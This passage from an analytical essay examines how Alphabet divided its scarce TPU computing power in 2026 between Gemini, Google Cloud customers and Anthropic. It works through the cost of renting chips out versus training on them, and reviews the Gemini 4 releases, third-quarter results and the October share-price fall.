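Google starts choosing among competing uses of its computing power before it buys anything. Ashkenazi explained the process at a Morgan Stanley conference in March (transcript in Alphabet, 2026). Google first adds up the computing power that its businesses and customers want, then estimates the cost and the likely return from each use. Some returns are near and fairly certain, while others are distant, as they were for the early experiments of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. Google treats Gemini as a foundation for all its businesses. It then tracks demand frequently and can move chips between uses, which is easier because most of the company runs on TPUs.

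Demand has exceeded supply for several quarters, so somebody has to get less than they want. Pichai set out the order of priority in July in two answers, first to Sheridan and later to Mark Shmulik of Bernstein. CRN's *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* prints the answer to Sheridan at length.

1. Google sets aside what it thinks it needs to develop AI at the frontier. Pichai called this the "first priority" and the foundation for everything else.
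2. Search, YouTube, Google Cloud and other core products share what remains.
3. Within Cloud, most of the chips run Google's own models for business customers, including the models inside its security and data-analysis products.
4. For customers who want the chips themselves, Google increasingly puts TPUs in the customers' own data centres, or in other sites such as those of its joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone.

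The arrangements in the fourth step save space and electricity in Google's data centres, but they do not save TPUs, because DeepMind cannot use a chip in Anthropic's building. They therefore help researchers more if Google's main shortage is data-centre capacity rather than chips.

Ashkenazi said in March that about half of Google's machine-learning computing power, or slightly more, would go to Cloud in 2026. This is consistent with Pichai's ranking, because the first priority need not get the largest share, and Cloud's half includes the chips that run Gemini for businesses. But the ranking is hard to check without knowing how much computing power Google sets aside in the first step. If executives set aside little for Gemini, it could come first and still lose ground to laboratories that gave their models more.

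Google chose to rent outside capacity for its largest cloud customers, although it could have avoided the extra cost by taking chips away from Gemini. This is some evidence in Pichai's favour.

DeepMind then has to divide its own share. Before the 2023 merger, Google Brain gave each researcher credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where prices rose and fell with demand. Goldie recalled that colleagues pooled their credits and used credits from teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Google still keeps some computing power for individual researchers, but Dai said it becomes scarce when the company is training a large model. Researchers who want more computing power often choose short-term questions whose answers might improve the next Gemini.

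Pichai and the frustrated researchers could therefore both be right. Pichai mainly meant Gemini 4 by frontier development, so a DeepMind researcher with an unproven idea has to compete with both Gemini and Anthropic for chips. Small experiments are not always a substitute. Hassabis said in The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* that researchers "need a lot of chips" to test new ideas at a large enough scale.

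Concentrating on the next model can harm the one after it. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on Gemini, thought Google was giving too little computing power to post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model's skills after its initial training on a large body of data. He and his colleague Misha Laskin believed that reinforcement learning would be the next major area of progress. Unsure whether Google would agree, they left in 2024 to found ReflectionAI. Two years later Gemini was behind in coding, a skill that AI companies teach largely through reinforcement learning. Google staff had asked for more post-training chips, though providing them in 2024 might not have prevented Gemini from falling behind.

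### Selling to Anthropic

The conflict is sharpest with Anthropic, which has hired more people away from DeepMind than any other laboratory. If Kan and colleagues are right, Anthropic will buy more than a fifth of new TPUs through the end of 2027. Anthropic and Meta have also committed to renting many hundreds of thousands of TPUs from Google Cloud over that period.

Kan and colleagues object most to the terms on which Google sells computing power. They argue that Meta and SpaceX also sell spare computing power, but on terms that let them take it back when their own researchers need it. Google has signed long contracts and will not get the chips back for DeepMind.

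Kurian has said that selling to a competitor is a natural consequence of being a "platform company". Kan and colleagues take this as a sign that he does not believe AGI is coming, but there is an ordinary business reason for the policy. Many of Google Cloud's customers compete with some part of Google, and they might go elsewhere if they thought Google would cut them off to protect its own products.

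Google has also taken on some financial risk to win this business. It guaranteed billions of dollars in leases and debt so that Fluidstack, a data-centre startup, could deliver TPUs to Anthropic, according to The Information. If those arrangements fail, Google may have to cover payments that an ordinary chip seller would not owe.

Kan and colleagues expect Google Cloud to be earning about $73 billion a year from other companies' AI work by the end of 2027, along with $120 billion from TPU sales. They compare the total with the $12 billion a year they think Gemini earns. The comparison is uneven because the total is a forecast for late 2027, while the Gemini figure is an estimate for the second quarter of 2026. The $12 billion also presumably leaves out what Gemini adds to advertising, which Alphabet does not report separately.

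### A worked example: rent the chips out or train with them?

The opportunity cost of using something is the value of its best alternative use. The example below applies this to a block of TPUs. The price comes from an outside estimate, and the other figures are illustrative.

Suppose Google owns TPUs that draw one gigawatt of electricity, the industry's unit for measuring very large data centres, and a customer offers $35 billion to use them for five years. This is about what Kan and colleagues say a gigawatt of TPU systems would sell for. A real rent would be different because it would also have to cover the building and the electricity, but the figure gives a reasonable sense of scale.

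Google has already paid for the chips. If it uses them to train Gemini, it gives up the whole $35 billion, not just the profit it would have made. In return, it gets a better chance of having a leading model. Let Δp be the increase in that chance and V the extra value of a leading model to Alphabet, as in the earlier estimate of what investors inferred on August 5. Training is the better choice on average if

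Δp × V > the rent given up.

The table shows the smallest Δp that would justify training. In the last column, Google trains on the chips for one year, giving up $7 billion, and rents them out for the other four.

| V | Train for all five years | Train for one year, then rent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 3.5 percentage points | 0.7 percentage points |
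| $2 trillion | 1.75 percentage points | 0.35 percentage points |

So if a leading model is worth $1 trillion, Google should keep the chips for five years if they would raise its chances of building one from, say, 30% to more than 33.5%. Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley forecasts that Google will sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems for $84 billion in 2027, according to IEEE ComSoc. At that price, about $26 billion a gigawatt, the thresholds would be a quarter lower.

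These thresholds look low, but the chips might add almost nothing to Gemini's chances. The first gigawatt Google gives Gemini probably improves its chances much more than the fifth. More computing power also cannot make up for poor choices about what to train. Google's attempt in June to improve Gemini's coding by changing its training data had disappointing results, and more TPUs might not have saved it. If bad choices or slow decisions are the main problem, Δp is close to zero and Google should rent out the chips.

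Kan and colleagues' own forecast also implies that Google is right to sell its extra chips, because DeepMind would waste them if it has no chance of regaining the lead. Kan and colleagues could reply that DeepMind lost its chance partly because Google sold so many chips, but that would be a criticism of past decisions.

Their objection to long contracts is harder to answer. Google does not know how useful a gigawatt of computing capacity will be to Gemini in 2028. If it rents the chips out a year at a time, it can decide later whether to keep them for Gemini, but if it sells them, it has to decide now. Google should therefore want a higher price for a sale or a long contract than for a series of short ones. Customers building their own models prefer a sale or a long contract, because they need to know that they will have the chips.

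The calculation changes again when the customer is Anthropic. The chips may improve Anthropic's models and so reduce Google's chances of leading. With V at $1 trillion, each percentage point lost would cost Alphabet $10 billion. But Anthropic could buy some of the computing power elsewhere if Google refused, so supplying the chips would cause only part of that loss. Alphabet also owns shares in Anthropic, so it gets back some of the value that Gemini loses.

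### Dan Niles's Ford

V might also be small. Dan Niles, a Google shareholder, thought current models were good enough for 90% of the work people need done. He said "you don't need a Ferrari for this stuff" and "a Ford will work," in remarks that The Next Web quotes from CNBC's coverage.

Google's results fit this view quite well. Pichai reported that revenue from Search and related products grew 17% in the second quarter, while Google's flagship model was late and its rivals had better ones. Nearly 90% of Fortune 100 companies were using Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for workplaces, though a company may count as a user after a small trial, so that figure is weak evidence of how much they pay. But people using Search or summarising documents evidently did not abandon Google when Gemini fell to eighth or ninth place.

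Niles's percentage is a share of tasks, and the tenth that a Ford-level model cannot do could be worth far more than a tenth of the revenue. Coding is among the hardest things businesses ask of a model, and Anthropic built its lead in the business market largely on it, as Patel and Field pointed out. A company that pays a programmer a high salary may gladly pay extra for a model that makes fewer mistakes. Google would need to know how much customers will pay for these harder tasks.

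Good-enough models also face the most competition. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley advocates open models, which anyone can download and run. Google arguably benefits from them, because customers need computing power to run them and Google Cloud sells it. Google also publishes its own open models, called Gemma, which Pichai said people had downloaded more than 900 million times. But if a free model can do 90% of the work, Google will struggle to charge much for a Gemini model that does the same. Kan and colleagues already rate the best Chinese open models above Gemini 3.6 Flash. Niles's and Gurley's arguments therefore support selling computing power more than selling a mid-range Gemini.

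Pichai's reason for continuing is that Google's ordinary models depend on its most ambitious one. He told Sandler that Gemini 4 would be a baseline for developing later releases quickly. Google could instead build its ordinary models from another company's open model, but it would then have to wait for that company's improvements, which Google's competitors could also use.

### What a supplier without a leading model would lose

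If Google stopped developing frontier models, its cloud business would depend more on the companies that still did. Gemini uses a large number of TPUs, and Google won't lose that demand to another supplier. Without Gemini, Google would have to find other customers for those chips, and few companies buy them in such quantities. The Information describes the market for TPUs outside Google Cloud as relatively concentrated, and quotes Pichai's plan to supply a "select group of customers".

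A customer of that size can ask for lower prices, and may eventually need Google less. The Information has also reported that Anthropic was in talks with Samsung about manufacturing its own chip, though the talks may fail and designing a good AI chip takes years. While computing power is scarce, Google can find another buyer for whatever Anthropic does not take. The dependence would become a serious problem only if supply caught up with demand, because Google would then have spare chips and no leading model to use them.

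Google would also find it harder to keep researchers. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said that the people leaving were "not interested in commercialising AI". He thought they wanted to be part of history, which they saw being made at Anthropic and OpenAI. This fits Shazeer and Jumper, who went to those two companies, better than it fits Dean's group, who decided to start something new.

Field said many researchers also cared about an employer's values as much as its pay, and that Dean had been one of the last senior people at Google willing to speak publicly about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Her sources inside the company said he had kept a lot of people there. A better model would not bring those people back if they left over Google's work for the Pentagon.

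Still, Luria's argument points to a possible loss that the worked example leaves out. When Google rents out a block of chips, a researcher who wanted to use them may leave, and may be working for the customer by the time the contract ends and Google gets the chips back.

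## What Google spent and released after August

Google continued to build frontier models while selling chips to its competitors, and on October 28, 2026, it announced a model that ranked first on a closely watched index. The next day, Alphabet's shares had their worst day on record.

### Argon, Carbon and Neon

In early September, Google's best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was still tenth on the Artificial Analysis index. Fortune (2026) reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, posted "gemini who?" after a new Meta model passed all of Google's.

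Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro, the model it had promised for June. Instead, on September 30, it showed its next-generation model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Google built Argon for long tasks in software engineering, finance, law and cybersecurity. Google said Argon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks. The same day, Bloomberg reported that some Google employees who had tested Argon found it lacking, but Google said this was inaccurate.

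Google launched Argon more widely in mid-October, two weeks before Alphabet's third-quarter earnings call. In 网易's Chinese translation of the call, *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), Pichai says that use of Argon on Google's developer platform grew 3.5 times as fast in its first week as use of Gemini 3 had after its launch, even though Google was short of computing power to run Argon.

Pichai announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on the day of the call. He said it outperformed Argon in almost every area and ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index, with 59 points. Google gave Carbon to trusted cybersecurity defenders first and planned to widen access later, while the US government ran its own tests.

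Google's lead was short. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered the index in second place. Google released Gemini 4 Neon that month, which Artificial Analysis described on November 18 as a small improvement on Carbon at about 17% lower cost per task. Carbon had scored 59, so Neon probably did not catch Fable, and by late November Google was close to the front but no longer led. The lower cost may matter more to a business that runs the same task thousands of times a day.

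### What one index can show

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, and the result may not apply directly to every use. If all nine tests counted equally, a model that scored ten points below a rival on one would lose only 1.1 points overall. Carbon could therefore rank first and still be behind in coding, the weakness that had delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro.

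Developers can also train a model to do well on benchmarks, as Mills points out, so it may perform worse for customers than its score suggests. Pichai offered some evidence from within Google, saying that the Chrome, advertising and Search teams had used Argon to deliver 35% more code with 30% fewer errors within a few weeks. That is encouraging, but Google chose which teams to report, and producing more code doesn't always mean the code is better.

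A ranking also does not measure how much computing power Google used to reach it. A laboratory that needs twice as many chips as its rivals for the same score will find it harder to keep up with them, especially if paying customers want those chips too.

### Cloud grew without a leading model

Alphabet's third-quarter results cover July to September, before Argon's wider launch. The best Gemini model that most customers could buy in those months was a Flash model well behind the leading models. Google Cloud's revenue still rose 103% from a year earlier, to $30.7 billion, and its operating income more than tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

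| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | $20.0 billion | $24.8 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Cloud growth over a year | 63% | 82% | 103% |
| Cloud backlog at end of quarter | over $460 billion | $514 billion | $561 billion |
| Search growth over a year | 19% | 17% | 12% |
| Capital expenditure | $35.7 billion | $44.9 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Free cash flow | $10.1 billion | −$5.9 billion | −$9.1 billion |

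This is good evidence that Cloud can grow quickly for at least a few quarters even if Gemini isn't a leading model. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because much of Cloud's revenue comes from contracts signed earlier, and some of those customers may have expected Gemini to catch up. Alphabet's managers also said that businesses using Gemini go on to buy more storage, databases and security software.

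Sales of complete TPU systems again contributed to the growth, but Alphabet did not say how much. SemiAnalysis estimated that Cloud grew by about 73% in the second quarter excluding these sales. TPU system sales would have had to reach about $4.5 billion in the third quarter, nearly four times the second-quarter estimate, for the rest of Cloud to have grown at the same rate. If they were lower, growth in the rest of Cloud also accelerated. Alphabet's managers said that growth was extremely strong even without the systems.

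The backlog rose by $47 billion in three months, so customers signed new contracts faster than Google delivered on existing ones. Alphabet expects to turn just over 55% of the backlog into revenue within two years. That would average about $39 billion a quarter, roughly 25% more than Cloud's third-quarter revenue.

Search was the weak point, with revenue growing 12% when analysts had expected 15%, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). But Pichai said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, so people had not abandoned Google for rivals with better models. Management partly attributed the slowdown to AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, where queries were growing fast but currently earned less. It also cited exchange rates and lower advertising spending in some industries.

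A better Gemini would not necessarily fix this, and could make it worse if it moved more people to AI Mode before Google had worked out how to sell advertising there. Google was adding advertisements to more of its AI answers and testing ways for AI agents to make purchases.

### Paying for the expansion

Alphabet's capital expenditure more than doubled from a year earlier, to $51.4 billion, while cash from operations fell 13% to $42.3 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that capital expenditure was 121% of cash from operations. Free cash flow over the previous 12 months dropped to $19.7 billion, from $53.3 billion three months earlier.

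Some of the shortfall was temporary. Alphabet paid a European Commission fine of $5.2 billion during the quarter. Without the fine, free cash flow would have been about −$3.9 billion. Alphabet also put $3.2 billion into inventory, which had reached $13.3 billion by the end of September. Much of that inventory appears to be TPU systems awaiting delivery. Kurian told analysts that Google had signed contracts for all its TPU-related inventory, so it should get that money back when it delivers the systems and customers pay.

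Alphabet kept its plan to spend $195–205 billion in 2026, including on data centres and chips, which left $63–73 billion for the fourth quarter. If cash from operations stayed at $42.3 billion, free cash flow that quarter would be between −$21 billion and −$31 billion.

Ashkenazi said that capital expenditure would "increase significantly" in 2027 and promised details with the next results (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). Gerut writes that spending is expected to reach $300 billion that year, but that figure did not come from Alphabet. The company's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some extending past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). The comparable total in June appears to have been $811 billion.

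Alphabet covered the gap by borrowing $28.7 billion in notes and selling $12.4 billion of new shares, and it bought back no shares. Luke Lango, an independent technology analyst quoted by Gerut, said Alphabet was "now funding the AI buildout with shareholders' money instead of its own cash". He thought customers clearly wanted what Google was building and that the problem was how to pay for the expansion.

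### How much of the money was for Gemini?

Capital expenditure doesn't measure Google's commitment to frontier models, which CNBC asked about, because it also pays for the data centres that serve cloud customers. S&P Global reports that Alphabet planned to put about 60% of its 2026 spending into servers and the rest into data centres and networking equipment. All of these can support Search, Gemini and Google Cloud.

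Alphabet does not list the cost of training Gemini separately in its results, but they can be used to estimate a rough upper limit. Ashkenazi had said in March that Cloud would get about half of Google's machine-learning computing power in 2026, or slightly more. If capital expenditure followed the same split, about $26 billion of the third-quarter total was for the rest of Google. Training Gemini accounted for only part of that, because Google also needs chips to answer searches, recommend videos and run the Gemini app for a billion users.

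Judging by Alphabet's operating accounts, Gemini's development probably cost less than $9.7 billion in the quarter. Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, earned $39.2 billion in operating income, and Cloud earned $11.1 billion. Together that is $9.7 billion more than Alphabet's total of $40.6 billion. The difference consists of losses at Alphabet's smaller companies, such as Waymo, and the costs it records at the parent-company level, including Gemini's development.

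Adding the two limits would count some chips twice, because a chip's price enters capital expenditure when Google buys it and operating costs later, as depreciation. Neither limit shows whether Gemini's share was rising, because Google could double its capital expenditure while giving Gemini a smaller part of it.

In February, Pichai told investors that limited supplies of computing power would affect both DeepMind and the cloud business all year, according to Fortune (2026). Supply constraints were still limiting the use of Argon in October, but that was a shortage of chips for running a finished model, so it does not show that researchers lacked chips to train the next one.

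Google also planned to rent more outside computing power in the fourth quarter, which would again reduce Cloud's margin somewhat. It was still paying for frontier models, but outsiders don't know how much computing power it gave up to build them.

### The 13% fall on October 29

Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading on October 28, to $289.95, according to Huamani. That implies a close of about $324 before the results. Bloomberg reported a 13% fall on October 29, which would have left the shares at roughly $282. That price would be about 25% below their August 4 close of $377 and 22% below their August 5 close of $362.

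*Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* (Miller, 2026) reports a loss of nearly $500 billion in market value, more than two and a half times the loss on August 5. Gerut's earlier figure of $280 billion is too low for the 11% after-hours fall reported with it, because 11% of Alphabet's value of about $4 trillion is about $440 billion.

Four out of five companies in the S&P 500 rose that day, according to Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026), and the index ended lower because of Alphabet's fall. Almost all of the 13% drop was therefore specific to the company.

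Carbon came out on the same day as the results, so their effects on the share price cannot be separated. Carbon is unlikely to have caused the fall, since a top-ranked model was good news. Miller blames disappointing earnings and concern about AI spending, and the details of the results support this.

Alphabet earned $2.12 a share, while analysts had forecast about $3.01. Lango argued that investors were reacting to a meaningless accounting loss on Alphabet's stake in SpaceX. Losses on investments reduced earnings by 55 cents a share, which explains most of the shortfall, but without them Alphabet would still have earned only $2.67, 11% below the forecast.

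Investors already knew that Alphabet planned to spend up to $205 billion in 2026 and much more in 2027, but the slowdown in Search was newer information. Search revenue was about $1.7 billion lower than it would have been with the 15% growth analysts expected. That shortfall is tiny compared with a loss of $500 billion, so investors must have also lowered their expectations for later years. Search pays for much of Alphabet's AI spending, and a plan that looked affordable with Search growing at 17% could look much riskier at 12%.

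David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors said Google Cloud had done its job, but "the problem is everything else". He worried that AI was eating into Search. Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives thought Cloud's fast growth mattered more than the weaker figure for Search, a much larger business. Neither argument depended on Gemini's ranking.

Argon does not seem to have given the shares a lasting lift either. They fell from about $335 on August 31 to about $324 just before the results, a period that included Argon's preview and launch. Other news may have offset a gain. Still, if investors had sold in August mainly because they thought Google would never again have a leading model, the shares should have recovered somewhat once it had one.

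If a leading model was worth $1 trillion to Alphabet, the August 5 loss would correspond to a 19-percentage-point drop in Google's chances of having one. If Carbon had restored all 19 points on October 28, it would have added $187 billion to Alphabet's value, and the bad news in the results would have had to remove about $690 billion to produce the actual loss. More likely, Carbon changed investors' expectations by much less. They may have already allowed for Gemini 4 after seeing Argon, doubted that Google would stay ahead, or thought a leading model was worth far less than $1 trillion.

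### How the August forecasts turned out

The least accurate forecast was SemiAnalysis's claim that DeepMind had no chance of regaining the lead. Carbon reached first place less than three months later. Forecasters often judge such claims by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. If the event happens, a forecast of 0% scores 1, the worst possible result, while 10% scores 0.81 and 50% scores 0.25. Google's success shows that zero was wrong, at least for the lead on this index, but it does not prove that 10% was unreasonable, since events with a one-in-ten chance sometimes happen.

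Google led one index for a few weeks and soon fell behind Anthropic again, so Kan and colleagues could argue that it had not regained the lead. But they also expected that Google's future models would not be among the best. That part of the forecast looks wrong too, because Carbon was still close to the leaders after Anthropic and OpenAI released their next models.

Evidence at the time suggested the odds were above zero. In an August analysis, the forecasting company FutureSearch found Google's models about 15 points behind on the index and outside the top 15, but noted that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both ranked first at launch, the latter by four points. Two launches are a small sample, but they show that Google's rank between major releases was a poor guide to how its next large model would do.

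SemiAnalysis was more accurate about Gemini 3.5 Pro. Regardless of when Google decided to cancel the model, it never came out. The firm also correctly predicted that Meta and SpaceX would overtake Google, but Google passed them again when Carbon took first place.

Citi's analysts had expected Gemini 4 in the fourth quarter, with faster releases afterwards. Argon launched more widely in mid-October, Carbon followed two weeks later and Neon three weeks after that. Citi was right about the models, but its $447 price target looked much worse. The target still had months to run, but the shares were at $282 and would have to rise by almost 60% to reach it.

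Crockett's view that investors had overreacted was also a poor guide to the share price. Even before the third-quarter results, the shares were about 14% below their August 4 close. Most of what investors learned in October was about Search and cash flow, so the lower price does not prove that the August fall was justified. Someone who bought the shares on August 5 because they thought Google's AI work was in better shape than it looked could have been right about that and still lost more than a fifth of their money by October 29.

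Mulberry's forecast that losing Dean's group would set Google back for some time is harder to judge. Google released three large models in about five weeks, so Gemini 4's schedule showed little sign of a setback. But Google had started training Gemini 4 before the four left, and they may have helped design it. Google showed that it could finish a leading model without them, but whether it can also design one won't be clear until the next generation.

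Kavukcuoglu cannot take all the credit for Gemini 4, since Argon appeared only eight weeks after he took over as head of DeepMind. Supporters of the reorganisation had hoped for this quick run of models, but in July Pichai was already planning almost monthly releases.

Pichai also said that Google's AI had begun to help it train and release new models more quickly, and that this process, which he called recursive self-improvement, would speed up over the next 12 months. If he is right, Google may depend less on individual researchers than it did when Dean and Vinyals were leading Gemini. But Anthropic and OpenAI can use their models in the same way, and a laboratory with a better model may improve faster. Being a few months behind could then hurt Google more than it did in 2025.
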